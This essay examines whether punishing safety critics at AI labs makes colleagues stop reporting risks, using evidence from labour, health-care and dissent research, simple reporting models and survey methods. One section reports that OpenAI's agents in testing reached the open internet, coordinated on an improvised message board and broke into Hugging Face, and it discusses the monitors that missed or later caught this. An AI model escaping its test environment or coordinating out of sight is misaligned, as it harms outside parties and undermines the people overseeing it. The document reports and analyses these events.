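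A person with a weaker safety net might also be quicker to accept a settlement, which the agency counts as a complaint with merit. That would raise the merit rate even if no one was silenced. Dahl and Knepper checked for this by separating settlements from the agency's own findings of reasonable cause, and got similar results.

Six other states shortened the period of benefits without reducing the weekly amount. The share of charges with merit rose in Georgia much as it had in North Carolina, but the other five states showed no consistent pattern. Their cuts averaged only about $2,000 a person, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Recessions also had a weaker effect. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the chance that a charge had merit by only 0.5 to 0.7 percent of its usual level, or about 2.5 percent over the Great Recession.

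Another weakness of the method is that the share of serious reports can rise for several reasons. In 2023, Pennsylvania hospitals' reports of serious events rose by 20.6 percent, faster than their reports as a whole. By the logic of the harassment study, this could mean that staff had stopped reporting minor events. It could equally mean that hospitals were harming more patients or had changed how they classified events. A lab whose safety reports became more serious after a dismissal would have the same difficulty identifying the cause.

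The size of the effect won't carry over to AI labs. Seven thousand dollars is a lot to a low-paid worker with no savings, but it is less than 2 percent of the $400,000 that a sanction might cost the researcher in the earlier example. A victim of harassment has also experienced what she reports, so she can be fairly sure it happened.

The order in which reports disappear may carry over to AI safety teams. If reports of ambiguous findings, such as the six odd runs, disappear first, executives might even think that reporting had improved, because fewer of the remaining reports would be false alarms.

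### Safety complaints when losing a job costs less

By the same reasoning, more generous benefits should lead to more complaints. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This pattern supports fear as the explanation, since better benefits should matter most to people who expect to need them.

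*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a summary of a version of the same research, estimates that a law completely protecting whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9 percent. If 100 employees complain now, about 137 would complain under such a law, so the risk of losing a job suppresses about 27 percent of the complaints employees would otherwise make.

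That is very close to the 28 percent from North Carolina, mostly by coincidence. The North Carolina figure is the effect of halving a benefit, while the 36.9 percent is a projection of what would happen if no whistleblower ever lost a job. No increase in benefits has come close to achieving that.

The two studies also seem to disagree about numbers, since safety complaints rose when dismissal became less costly, while harassment charges hardly changed when it became more costly. This may be because harassment responds more quickly to workers' fear than safety conditions do. A supervisor who believes that nobody will dare to complain can behave worse the same day, whereas a factory doesn't remove the guards from its machines because unemployment benefits have changed. According to the safety study's summary, higher benefits did not cause more misconduct.

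The rise in violations suggests that many of the additional safety complaints were justified, although inspectors who visit because of a weak complaint may find an unrelated problem. Additional complaints can also be useful even if they lower the average quality. If inspectors confirm 40 of 100 complaints, and with better benefits they confirm 50 of 137, the share confirmed falls from 40 to 36 percent, but inspectors find ten more hazards.

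Dahl and Knepper mention several related results. Matthew Johnson and colleagues found that serious injuries fell by 12 percent in states that protected whistleblowers from dismissal in the 1970s and 1980s. Grittner and Johnson found that Hispanic workers became less willing to complain about poor conditions under Secure Communities, a US immigration enforcement programme, and that injury rates then rose. Their study is a little closer to general deterrence than the studies of benefits, because workers could have stopped complaining after seeing what happened to somebody else. But fear of deportation is different from fear of a bad reference, and stricter enforcement also raised the personal risk for some workers.

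Protection may matter more for complaints to outsiders than for complaints to a boss. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed retail and food-service workers about breaches of labour law. For every 1,000 workers, their figures work out to about 380 who had experienced a violation, 100 who had complained to anyone and five who had gone to a government agency. Complaints to the government were eight times as common among union members, who usually have someone to defend them. The data are self-reported, and the comparison is only a correlation. Unions also tell members which agency to contact, so part of the difference may come from knowing where to complain rather than from feeling protected.

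### Which results come closest to a lab

None of these studies followed a small team of experts who had all known the punished person. The Vaught case comes closest because the people who might fall silent were skilled professionals who had seen what happened to a peer after she reported a problem. The scientists Kempner studied did work more like a safety researcher's, but they were the targets themselves. A reader who cares more about whether the punished person worked in the same building could reasonably put the union elections first. The benefit studies come last because nobody was visibly punished, even though they are the best designed and measured what people did.

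| Evidence, closest first | Main difference from a punished critic's team | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses after the Vaught verdict (Dekeseredy and colleagues) | She was a stranger who had reported her own error | Expectations | All eight thought reporting might suffer |
| Pennsylvania hospitals after the verdict (Kepner; Kepner and Jones) | Reports by all staff, required by law | Actual reports | No lasting fall |
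| Scientists on the grant list (Kempner) | They were the targets, and kept their money | Self-reported behaviour | 51% removed words; 24% reframed or dropped studies |
| Union elections (Goldberg and colleagues) | Secret ballot, with dismissals counted among other unlawful tactics | Votes | No more effect than lawful campaigning |
| Workplace safety complaints (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos) | No visible punishment; losing a job cost less | Actual complaints | More complaints and violations |
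| Harassment charges (Dahl and Knepper) | No visible punishment; losing a job cost more | Actual charges | Share with merit up 7 points; number little changed |

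## When colleagues protest, resign or leak instead of falling silent

Some colleagues protest or resign after a dismissal. Within days of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, more than a thousand Google employees had signed an open letter of protest, and more than 2,600 eventually did. Two engineers resigned over her treatment early the next year. In April 2021, Samy Bengio, a senior research manager who had been Gebru's boss and had publicly defended her, announced that he was leaving too.

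In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for people who think their organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, so they have more time to try voice. Later versions of the model added neglect, which means staying but caring less. A researcher who stops looking for odd test runs is neglecting her work rather than staying silent.

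Resignations can weaken protest inside an organization. Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have been the most effective at complaining. But managers may listen more carefully to someone they know could leave.

### Saudi critics and their followers

Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, tested whether imprisoning well-known critics silences other people. They searched news and human rights reports for prominent Saudis whom the government had imprisoned over their online activity between 2010 and early 2017, and found 49, of whom 36 still had active Twitter accounts. They studied tweets from those 36, from about 30,000 people who had replied to, mentioned or retweeted them, and from 14 similar critics who had stayed free. Arabic speakers rated tweets as critical, neutral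 or supportive. To check that changes in the number of tweets were more than chance, Pan and Siegel repeated the comparison 10,000 times with random dates instead of the real ones.

| Group | Number | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imprisoned critics | 36, of whom 25 were out of prison by the end | Fewer tweets; average attitude to the regime, on a scale from −1 to 1, went from −0.7 before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release |
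| Their followers | About 30,000 | More critical tweets, but the increase was not consistently statistically significant |
| Similar critics who stayed free | 14 | No significant change in the number of tweets or their tone |
| The Saudi public | Google users | Searches for the prisoners' names jumped, then soon returned to normal |

Prison affected the critics themselves. One liberal activist had defended the Arab Spring before his arrest, but after his release he praised a television interview with Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Over the following year, the released critics became negative about the regime again, though less so than before their arrest. Even so, other users retweeted each of their tweets about 60 times on average in the year after release, compared with 13 times in the year before arrest.

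The study is better evidence that the followers weren't silenced than that the arrests made them bolder. Their tweets did become more critical on average, but some of the increases could be chance. The sample also included only followers who had mentioned a critic at least once before the arrest and once after it, so it left out some of the people most likely to have been frightened. About 19 percent of everyone who had mentioned a critic before the arrest never did so again. Many had probably just lost interest, but some may have been afraid. The total number of mentions held steady even when Pan and Siegel included those people.

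Pan and Siegel suggest two reasons why other people kept talking. Each follower was one of thousands doing something that took a few seconds, so the risk to any one of them was tiny. The prominent critics who stayed free faced a serious risk. But they already knew that the government could arrest them at any time, so another arrest barely changed their estimate of it, as with the veteran in the earlier example. Some of these critics may also have been harder for the government to reach. Hala al-Dosari, whom the study matched with three imprisoned women's rights activists, had an academic post at Harvard by the time it was published.

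### How far this applies to a workplace

The effect of publicity is probably the finding that applies best to AI labs. Pan and Siegel expect a backlash when the punishment is visible and the target is prominent, as in most of the AI cases that reached the press. A lab that quietly moves an unknown researcher to a dull project is unlikely to provoke one, because few people would notice.

Most other differences between the Saudi case and an AI lab, however, suggest that punishment would deter more people at the lab. Pan and Siegel expect more deterrence where punishment is rare or falls on ordinary people, because observers then learn something new about their own risk. At many labs, the dismissal of a safety critic would be the first that most of the team had seen. A safety team also has perhaps ten or twenty members instead of thousands, and its managers know them all by name. The Saudi government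 couldn't quickly remove critical tweets, but a manager can drop someone from a meeting or decide who gets to read a test report.

A team may also behave differently from a crowd because its members see one another in person. Pan and Siegel contrast their result with a 2017 study by Christopher Sullivan and Christian Davenport of an organisation that met and protested in person. After the authorities acted against members at a protest, members who had not attended withdrew from the organisation. Pan and Siegel suggest that those who had attended may have looked down on them as uncommitted. A safety team could divide in the same way, between people who publicly defended a dismissed colleague and people who didn't.

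### What AI lab staff did in 2026

Lab staff were willing to speak publicly about AI risk before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 28 July the signatories of a joint statement included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total later reached 1,171. If the dismissed researchers' count of 394 OpenAI signatories is right, about a third of those who signed worked there.

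Signing took less courage than one might infer from those numbers. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the statement as a demand to slow AI down, but *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) only asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. It accused no employer of wrongdoing and revealed no secrets. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it, and an engineer runs little risk by publicly agreeing with her company's leaders. The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn* is a better test of courage because it criticised the companies' own secrecy agreements. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

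The statement may still have made later objections easier. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A team lacks common knowledge when each member mistakes the others' silence for agreement. After July, a worried OpenAI employee knew that hundreds of colleagues shared her general concern about speed, but not whether any of them had doubts about the next release.

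In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and gave dire public warnings about where AI was heading. NPR reported that the warnings caught the attention of lawmakers and that the break-in at Hugging Face contributed to the resignation, although the agents responsible belonged to OpenAI. Coxon was not responding to a colleague's punishment, so the case is weak evidence about whether punishment deters dissent, but it shows that a single researcher who left a lab that autumn could find a large audience.

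There is less evidence of protest inside OpenAI after the October dismissals. Forlini described a continuing debate among the staff a week later, but mentioned no petition, walkout or resignation over them. Google's employees had gathered more than a thousand signatures in less time. OpenAI sent its memo denying retaliation the day before the three researchers spoke out, which suggests that colleagues were already asking questions. In their letter, the researchers said that talk about the dismissals was making people "afraid to speak". Wang, who could no longer lose her job at OpenAI for speaking out, urged employees to take a stand.

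The lack of visible protest doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff were afraid. Some may have believed the company, and others may have objected in meetings that no journalist heard about. Even the three researchers were selective about where they spoke, posting their accounts on X but not responding to NPR's interview requests.

### How protest and silence can grow together

The Google staff who signed the protest letter may still have been afraid to report a problem with a model. A petition usually repeats a view that many people already hold, and the signatories share the risk. The researcher with the six odd runs would be the only author of her report, and the information in it would be new to her managers. She could sign a petition and still leave the runs out of her report.

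People also differ in how much they could lose. In the earlier calculation, the researcher kept quiet once she thought the risk of losing $400,000 was above 7.5 percent. A colleague who valued reporting as much as she did, but had savings and an offer from another lab, might lose only $50,000. He would keep reporting until he thought the risk was above 60 percent. The offer also makes it easy for him to resign.

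Suppose a safety team has 20 members, each of whom notices two problems a year. Five have savings or outside offers and report everything they notice. The other 15 report 60 percent. The lab then dismisses a critic on another team. Three of the five resign in protest and the other two keep reporting everything, while the 15 become more cautious and report only 40 percent.

| | Before the dismissal | After it |
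|---|---|---|
| Problems the team notices | 40 | 34 |
| Reports from people with outside offers | 10 | 4 |
| Reports from everyone else | 18 | 12 |
| Total reports | 28 | 16 |
| Reporting rate | 70% | 47% |
| Public resignations | 0 | 3 |

A public protest is poor evidence that the people who remain feel safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that three members of a lab's safety team resign after a colleague is punished. Journalists who see the resignations might conclude that the lab has failed to frighten anyone. But executives would receive 12 fewer reports, six because the people who would have written them have left and six because those who stayed have grown more cautious. The team would also overlook six problems it would once have noticed, unless the lab hired equally observant replacements.

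### From internal channels to the press

A dismissal can also change where people take their concerns. Suppose a researcher put her risk of being dismissed for reporting a concern under her own name at 5 percent before the lab punished a dissenter, and at 10 percent afterwards. She also thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the lab would find out if she spoke to a journalist, and that it would then certainly dismiss her. The two routes used to seem equally risky, but now speaking to a journalist seems half as risky as telling her manager. If the lab starts asking employees to unlock their phones, as OpenAI reportedly did, she might raise her estimate of being caught to 15 percent, which would give her reason to avoid both routes.

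Most people in the 2011 US survey who went outside their company had first tried to report the problem inside it. If reporting a problem internally at an early stage becomes too frightening, some employees may go straight to an outsider. The lab would then learn about the problem from a newspaper, perhaps after the release. Its managers might respond by restricting access to test results, which would leave fewer people able to notice the next problem.

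It is hard to tell whether this has happened at OpenAI. The Information's article about OpenAI's model designs appeared a month before the dismissals, so the dismissals can't have caused that leak. If the source was an employee other than the three researchers, that person may still work at OpenAI and know that three colleagues lost their jobs after a leak inquiry. They might stop talking to journalists, or they might conclude that raising the matter internally is even less safe than leaking.

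The press is also a poor substitute for an internal report when the evidence is technical and uncertain. A journalist can do little with six strange runs out of 200, especially if the source can't share the test software. Even people who go public often leave out what outsiders would need to judge their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the people behind *A Right to Warn* accused the company of recklessness without giving many details. The signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. After a dismissal, colleagues may therefore expose a clear scandal but tell nobody about an ambiguous test result.

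### When a backlash is more likely

Colleagues have more reason to protest if they believe a punishment was unjust, but they often can't judge whether it was. The dispute at Google began with a research paper, which other researchers could read and assess. Much of the dispute at OpenAI concerns private messages and secret model designs. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", which OpenAI disputes. A colleague who has seen none of the evidence can't tell which account is right, and may be unwilling to risk her job by protesting. A vague explanation of a punishment can therefore discourage protest as well as ordinary reports.

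A large group spreads the risk and shows people who are waiting for others to object that somebody already has. But most large groups form around a simple demand, such as that Google explain how it treated Gebru, which two thousand people can agree on. A technical objection is harder to organize around, because perhaps only four people know enough to say that a particular test was too short.

Outside options make protesting or leaving less risky, and prominent AI researchers tend to have good ones. Fortune reported in October 2024 that Schulman and Jan Leike had left OpenAI for Anthropic, and that Ilya Sutskever had founded his own company. Leike said publicly that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". A junior researcher on a work visa can't assume that a rival would hire her after she said the same thing. When people with good offers leave, the team also loses some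 of its protection, because its most secure members are often the ones who can risk objecting first.

Public attention gives a protest a better chance of getting a response. OpenAI answered the three researchers' letter publicly within a day. The company said it remained committed to outside evaluators, according to NPR, but it did not give the details about the dismissals that colleagues would have needed to judge their own risk. Attention also tends to fade, as it did in the Saudi search data. A colleague deciding six months later whether to report a doubtful test result would have to act without that attention.

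## How much risk information a lab could lose

A lab loses a piece of risk information only if everyone who has it keeps quiet. If a researcher says nothing about six odd runs, a colleague who saw the same results may still mention them. So the damage from punishing a critic depends on how many people know about each problem and how frightened they are.

Suppose n people know of a risk and each has the same probability r of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that any one of them keeps quiet is 1 − r, and the chance that they all do is (1 − r)^n. The chance that at least one person reports the risk is therefore

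1 − (1 − r)^n

In an invented example, a dismissal lowers r, the chance that any one person who knows of a risk reports it, from 50 to 30 percent. If eight people know of the risk, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 99.6 to 94 percent. If only two people know, it falls from 75 to 51 percent. The group of eight still reports most risks, but the number it leaves unreported rises from 4 in every 1,000 to 58, about 15 times as many.

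### Three estimates from other fields

Research from other fields can provide rough replacements for the invented figures. In the most recent large surveys, about 64 percent of people who saw misconduct reported it, so r can start at that value.

In the low case, punishing a critic leaves r at 64 percent. This fits the union elections that Goldberg and colleagues studied and Pennsylvania's hospital reports after RaDonda Vaught's conviction, neither of which showed a clear effect.

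The middle case uses the estimate that the risk of losing a job suppresses about 27 percent of workplace safety complaints. Cutting r by 27 percent lowers it to 47 percent.

The high case is based on Kempner's survey, in which 51 percent of the scientists removed sensitive words from their grant applications. If 51 percent of a lab's reports became so mild that no reader saw the danger, r would in effect fall to 31 percent.

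| Case | r after the punishment | One witness | Two witnesses | Eight witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 64% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Middle | 47% | 47% | 72% | 99% |
| High | 31% | 31% | 52% | 95% |

If two people knew about each of 100 risks, executives would never hear about 13 of them in the low case, 28 in the middle case and 48 in the high case.

All three estimates transfer poorly to AI labs, where objections are rarely secret and reports are rarely compulsory. The low case could miss a real effect of dismissals if employers break the law mainly when they expect to lose a union vote. The 27 percent in the middle case is the effect of the whole risk of losing a job, but one dismissal only adds to a risk that employees already knew about. The high case is based on people who were targeted themselves, not their colleagues, and it counts rewording as silence even though most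 of them considered the rewording cosmetic.

The timing of events around a famous punishment can make its effect look larger than it was. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air-traffic controllers in 1981, and the annual number of union elections fell by half in the early 1980s. But Farber and Western found in *Ronald Reagan and the Politics of Declining Union Organization* that the fall had begun before the strike.

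The starting figure is doubtful too. If r started at 40 percent, the rate Gallup found, the chance that at least one of two witnesses reports a problem would be 64, 50 or 35 percent in the three cases. Because r is so uncertain, it would be more useful for a lab to find out how many people witness a problem than to estimate r. Even in the high case, the damage is limited when eight people know about a problem and act separately.

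### When witnesses do not decide separately

Witnesses on the same team often don't decide independently, because they have all seen the same dismissal. In the invented example, r averages 30 percent after a dismissal. That average could come from a 40 percent chance that the dismissal silences the entire team and a 60 percent chance that it changes nothing, so that each person still reports half the time. With eight witnesses, the chance that anyone reports would then be 60 percent, instead of the 94 percent expected if they decided independently. Extra witnesses would barely help, since even a hundred of them would all keep quiet 40 percent of the time.

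A team can also do better than the formula predicts. If two colleagues agree to take turns reporting the problems they both notice, each reports only half of those problems, but the lab still hears about all of them.

Without such an agreement, each may leave the job to the other, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, studied this with a game in which one player divided a pot of money among the others. Only some of these players, the insiders, knew how big the pot was. The outsiders could reject an offer that seemed unfair. When the pot was small, insiders had a selfish reason to reveal its size, because outsiders might otherwise reject a low but fair offer. When the pot was large, insiders gained nothing by revealing its size, so only concern for the outsiders could explain why they did.

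Close to 60 percent of insiders revealed the size of the pot when nobody else could. When a second insider could also reveal it, the share fell to 20 percent for large pots. If the two insiders decided independently, there was a 36 percent chance that at least one spoke up, so the outsiders would have been better off with a single insider. For small pots, where speaking up was in the insiders' own interest, adding a second insider caused no such drop.

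Most safety reports resemble the large pot, because other people get nearly all the benefit. Nobody in the game faced punishment, so this reason for silence is separate from fear and could add to its effect. The effect may be weaker on a team whose members can ask each other who will report something.

Diffusion of responsibility could even soften the impact of a dismissal. If a team left awkward findings to its best-known critic, his colleagues know he won't raise them once he has gone, and some may feel responsible for the first time. Whether they act on that feeling depends on how much the dismissal frightened them, and we can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

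### Secrecy reduces the number of witnesses

Labs have good reasons to limit how many employees can see sensitive work. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Employees with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some employees had long worried that this made secrets easy to steal. According to a court filing, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

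OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, and says it keeps much of the most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. These measures address one of the dangers employees had warned about, but they may also leave fewer people able to notice other dangers.

Suppose stricter access rules reduce the number of people who know about a risk from eight to two. If r is 64 percent, the chance that someone reports it falls from almost 100 percent to 87 percent. If the lab then punishes a critic and r falls to 47 percent, as in the middle case, the chance drops by another 15 points. If eight people had still known, the same punishment would have lowered it by less than one point. Anonymity also protects people less on such a small project, so secrecy may lower r as well as n.

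A lab could limit this loss by giving an outside evaluator or a separate internal reviewer access to each secret project. This person's pay and promotion wouldn't depend on the project's manager, so a dismissal on the team would be less likely to silence them. One such person may therefore limit the loss more than several extra team members would.

### Whether anyone acts on a report

A report reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing (Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, The New York Times, republished in Business Standard, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible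 so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no safeguards.

The reporters saw the messages, so the warnings are well documented. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' accounts. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, an OpenAI spokesman said the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

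OpenAI missed later chances too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's own technical account described several such missed signs.

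At least one person had reported the problem, so a higher r in the formula would not have helped unless further reports had changed the executives' minds. The case is therefore poor evidence that fear led to the break-in, and better evidence that a lab can fail to prevent an incident even when its employees speak up.

Acting on the emails could plausibly have prevented the break-in, but this is hard to prove. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists monitoring as one of four parts of the company's plan to prevent a repeat. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But engineers who build monitors after an incident know what to look for. Executives may also have received many other requests for safeguards that would have delayed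 a release, and news stories rarely cover warnings that no incident followed.

OpenAI also seems not to have told Congress about the warnings. Twenty House Democrats wrote to the company on 29 October that its reply to an earlier letter, sent on 31 August, had not mentioned the warnings. A report can therefore reach a company's leaders without reaching the people outside who oversee the company.

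The simplest way to include this last step is to multiply the formula by the chance that managers act once they know. If that chance is 30 percent, a lab with eight witnesses would fix about 30 percent of its risks before a punishment and 28 percent afterward, even in the high case. Fear would then leave far fewer risks unfixed than the managers' indifference would.

That calculation assumes that a second or third report adds nothing. Suppose instead that each report separately has a 30 percent chance of prompting action. A witness who reports 64 percent of the time then has a 19 percent chance of getting a problem fixed, and eight such witnesses have a combined chance of 82 percent. In the high case, that combined chance falls to 54 percent. When managers need several reminders before they act, fear can leave many more problems unfixed, even in a lab with so many witnesses that someone nearly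 always reports the problem.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on why managers ignore a report. If a manager was busy and forgot, a second email may help. If executives have already decided to put a fixed release date first, eight emails may achieve no more than two. AsiaOne reports that some employees who raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Employees who conclude this may stop reporting because it seems futile, so failing to act on current reports can lower r for later ones.

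### Which reports disappear first

So far r has been the same for every problem, but a researcher would give up some reports much more easily than others. In the earlier calculation, she valued a fix at $100,000 and a sanction would cost her $400,000. Suppose she has a clear finding with a 30 percent chance of leading to a fix and an ambiguous one with a 22 percent chance. Reporting the clear finding is worth $30,000 to her, and reporting the ambiguous one is worth $22,000. If she puts the risk of a sanction at 5 percent, the expected cost of each report is $20,000 and she reports both. At 6 percent the cost rises to $24,000, and she reports only the clear one.

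This matches the evidence from harassment charges, where the weakest cases seemed to disappear first. Unclear definitions can also prevent reports. In *Nurses’ knowledge and understanding of obstacles encountered them when administering resuscitation medications*, a study of 200 nurses in Palestine, 58 percent agreed that errors went unreported partly because nurses and hospitals defined them differently. A lab has even fewer settled definitions. For example, there is no agreed number of odd runs out of 200 that counts as a problem.

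People also report problems less consistently when they aren't directly involved. In *The Proportion of Self-Reported Medication Administration Errors and Associated Factors*, 73.7 percent of nurses described good reporting habits, but their reporting varied more for repeated errors and for incidents that did not directly involve them. The same could happen with safety researchers, whose most useful findings are often about a model that another team trained.

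Early reports are easy to put off because waiting seems harmless. A researcher can tell herself that she will rerun the test next week, or that someone else will notice if the fault is real. Reporting an early suspicion may also mean writing an email that nobody asked for, whereas a nurse who catches a mistake before it hurts anyone normally has a form for reporting it.

Unwelcome reports are more likely to be punished to begin with. A finding that a test needs better documentation is unlikely to annoy anyone, but one that could delay a release may anger the manager who promised the date. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a study of hospitals in Jeddah, between 50 and 60 percent of nurses agreed with not reporting an error for reasons such as their manager's reaction or being labelled a troublemaker. The study measured attitudes at one time, so it can't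 show how much a punishment would add to this reluctance. It suggests that a manager's likely reaction would affect reporting even if the lab had never dismissed anyone.

Losing ambiguous reports arguably does little harm, because most are false alarms. Suppose a lab receives 100 reports a year. Of these, 20 are clear, including 15 about real risks, and 80 are ambiguous, including only eight about real risks. If fear stops staff from filing half of the ambiguous reports, the total falls by 40 percent, but the lab loses only four of its 23 reports about real risks, or 17 percent. Managers would also have more time to investigate the remaining reports.

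Those four risks could still be the most useful ones to hear about. An ambiguous sign often comes weeks before a clear one, when the lab can still repeat a test or change the training without delaying a release. By the time the evidence is clear, the model may already be in use. If a software fault turns out to explain the researcher's six runs, checking them will have taken perhaps a few days.

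## How to survey people who are afraid to answer

A lab can't count the concerns its staff never reported, so it has to ask about them. The people with the most to tell also have the strongest reasons to answer falsely or not at all.

Suppose 16 of the 40 people in a lab's safety department are afraid to raise concerns, and the lab surveys all of them. The 24 who aren't afraid answer truthfully. Of the 16 who are, six ignore the survey, five claim to feel safe and five admit their fear. The lab gets 34 answers and concludes that 15 percent of its safety staff are afraid, when the real figure is 40 percent. Then it dismisses a critic, and the number who are afraid rises to 24. Twelve of them ignore the next survey, eight claim to feel safe and four admit their fear. Four out of 28 answers is 14 percent, so the survey shows a slight improvement even though the number of people who are afraid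 has risen by half.

Leaving out names doesn't help much on a small team. If the researcher with the six odd runs is the only one of eight people who writes test software, her job title identifies her. Her answers to two seemingly harmless questions, about which office she uses and how long she has worked there, might also identify her.

### Fear, futility and what people actually did

US federal agencies must survey their staff every year, and OPM, the government's personnel agency, sets ten compulsory items. One item in OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) has employees rate how far they agree that they can report a suspected breach of a law or official rule "without fear of reprisal". The question about fear is clear but narrow. The researcher could truthfully agree and still be afraid to mention six odd test runs, because they don't break any law. People who have never thought about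 the matter will probably choose the middle of the scale. In a draft of the 2021 questionnaire, OPM (2021) gave them a "Do Not Know" option.

England's National Health Service (NHS) asks staff separately about fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile. It asks whether they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, and whether they are confident that their organisation would address those concerns. Another pair of questions covers concerns of any kind. *Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports the 2024 results.

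| Kind of concern | Feel safe raising it | Expect the organisation to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.5% | 56.8% |
| Anything | 61.8% | 49.5% |

At least 14 percent of NHS staff must have felt safe raising a clinical concern without expecting anyone to act on it. If the NHS had asked only about fear, as OPM does, it would have missed this problem.

Asking the wider question also reveals more unease. In the 2025 survey, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning, 28.9 percent of staff did not say they would feel secure raising concerns about clinical practice, and 39.7 percent did not say they felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them. These figures include people who chose the middle of the scale, so not all of them are afraid, but a frightened person who doesn't want to lie may well choose the middle too.

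All these items measure beliefs. "Would you report a safety problem?" does too, and it invites a flattering answer. Far more people told Gallup they would report misconduct than had done so. "Did you withhold a safety concern in the past three months?" is about past behavior. After a dismissal, 36 out of 40 people might still say they would report a problem, while the number who have withheld a concern rises from three to nine.

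The number of people who withheld a concern also depends on how many had one. If ten people had a concern in the spring and four had one in the summer, and three withheld theirs each time, the count stays the same but the share who kept silent rises from 30 to 75 percent. A lab therefore needs to ask both whether people had a concern and whether they withheld it. The answers will still leave out anyone who has talked herself out of her concern.

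A researcher takes a bigger risk by saying she withheld a finding than by saying she is afraid, because she is admitting that she didn't do her job rather than criticising the lab. People may speak more freely about others. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier survey in which 20 percent of Bangladeshi garment workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1 percent said they had experienced it. Part of that gap arises because many people can witness the same incident. For the same reason, asking lab staff whether they know of a colleague who kept quiet could show that silence exists, but not how common it is.

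### Who sees the answers

The NHS Staff Survey (2025) requires each employer to hire an independent contractor. Staff send their answers straight to the contractor, and the employer gets only summaries. The contractor uses each employee's personal login number to send reminders and sort answers by department, so it could in principle identify people, even though their managers can't.

OPM used to play a similar role for most US agencies, but in June 2026 it announced that the agencies would run their own surveys. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, argues in *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) that leaders will now find it easier to look up individual answers. It expects some employees to avoid the survey or answer favourably out of fear. The Partnership had a stake in the old system because it based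 its own workplace rankings on such surveys, but the risk it describes is real. An AI lab creates the same risk when its own human resources department emails staff a survey.

An anonymous form with no login number may encourage candour, but OPM points out that it also lets one person answer several times. If 20 people answer truthfully and five say they are afraid, the result is 25 percent. One employee who sends in four extra forms reporting fear would raise it to 38 percent. OPM also tells agencies to explain exactly who will see the answers, because uncertainty about this is one of the most common reasons people don't take part.

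OPM and the NHS both protect small groups by withholding results for fewer than ten respondents, so a safety team of eight would get no result of its own. But a manager can sometimes work out the team's result by subtraction. If the published results show that nine of a department's 18 people are afraid, including three of the ten on its other team, then six of the eight on the safety team must be afraid. The contractor therefore has to check both the size of each group and whether any combination of published results reveals a withheld one. A unanimous answer also reveals what everyone in the group said, whatever the group's size.

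These rules do nothing about people who never reply. NHS England put the 2025 response rate at 49 percent. If 71 percent of those who replied felt secure, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 35 percent, if nobody who ignored the survey felt secure, to 86 percent, if they all did. The true share is probably nowhere near either extreme, because many health workers are just too busy to reply. OPM recommends checking whether those who replied resemble the whole workforce in characteristics such as grade and location. This would not detect fear, because a frightened engineer and a calm one may have the same grade and location.

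### Hiding the truth about each person

Surveyors can also collect answers in a form that doesn't reveal what any one person did. In a list experiment, they randomly split staff in half. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week". The other half sees the same four plus "I withheld a safety concern in the past three months". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first half averages 2.1 and the second averages 2.3, about 20 percent of staff withheld a concern.

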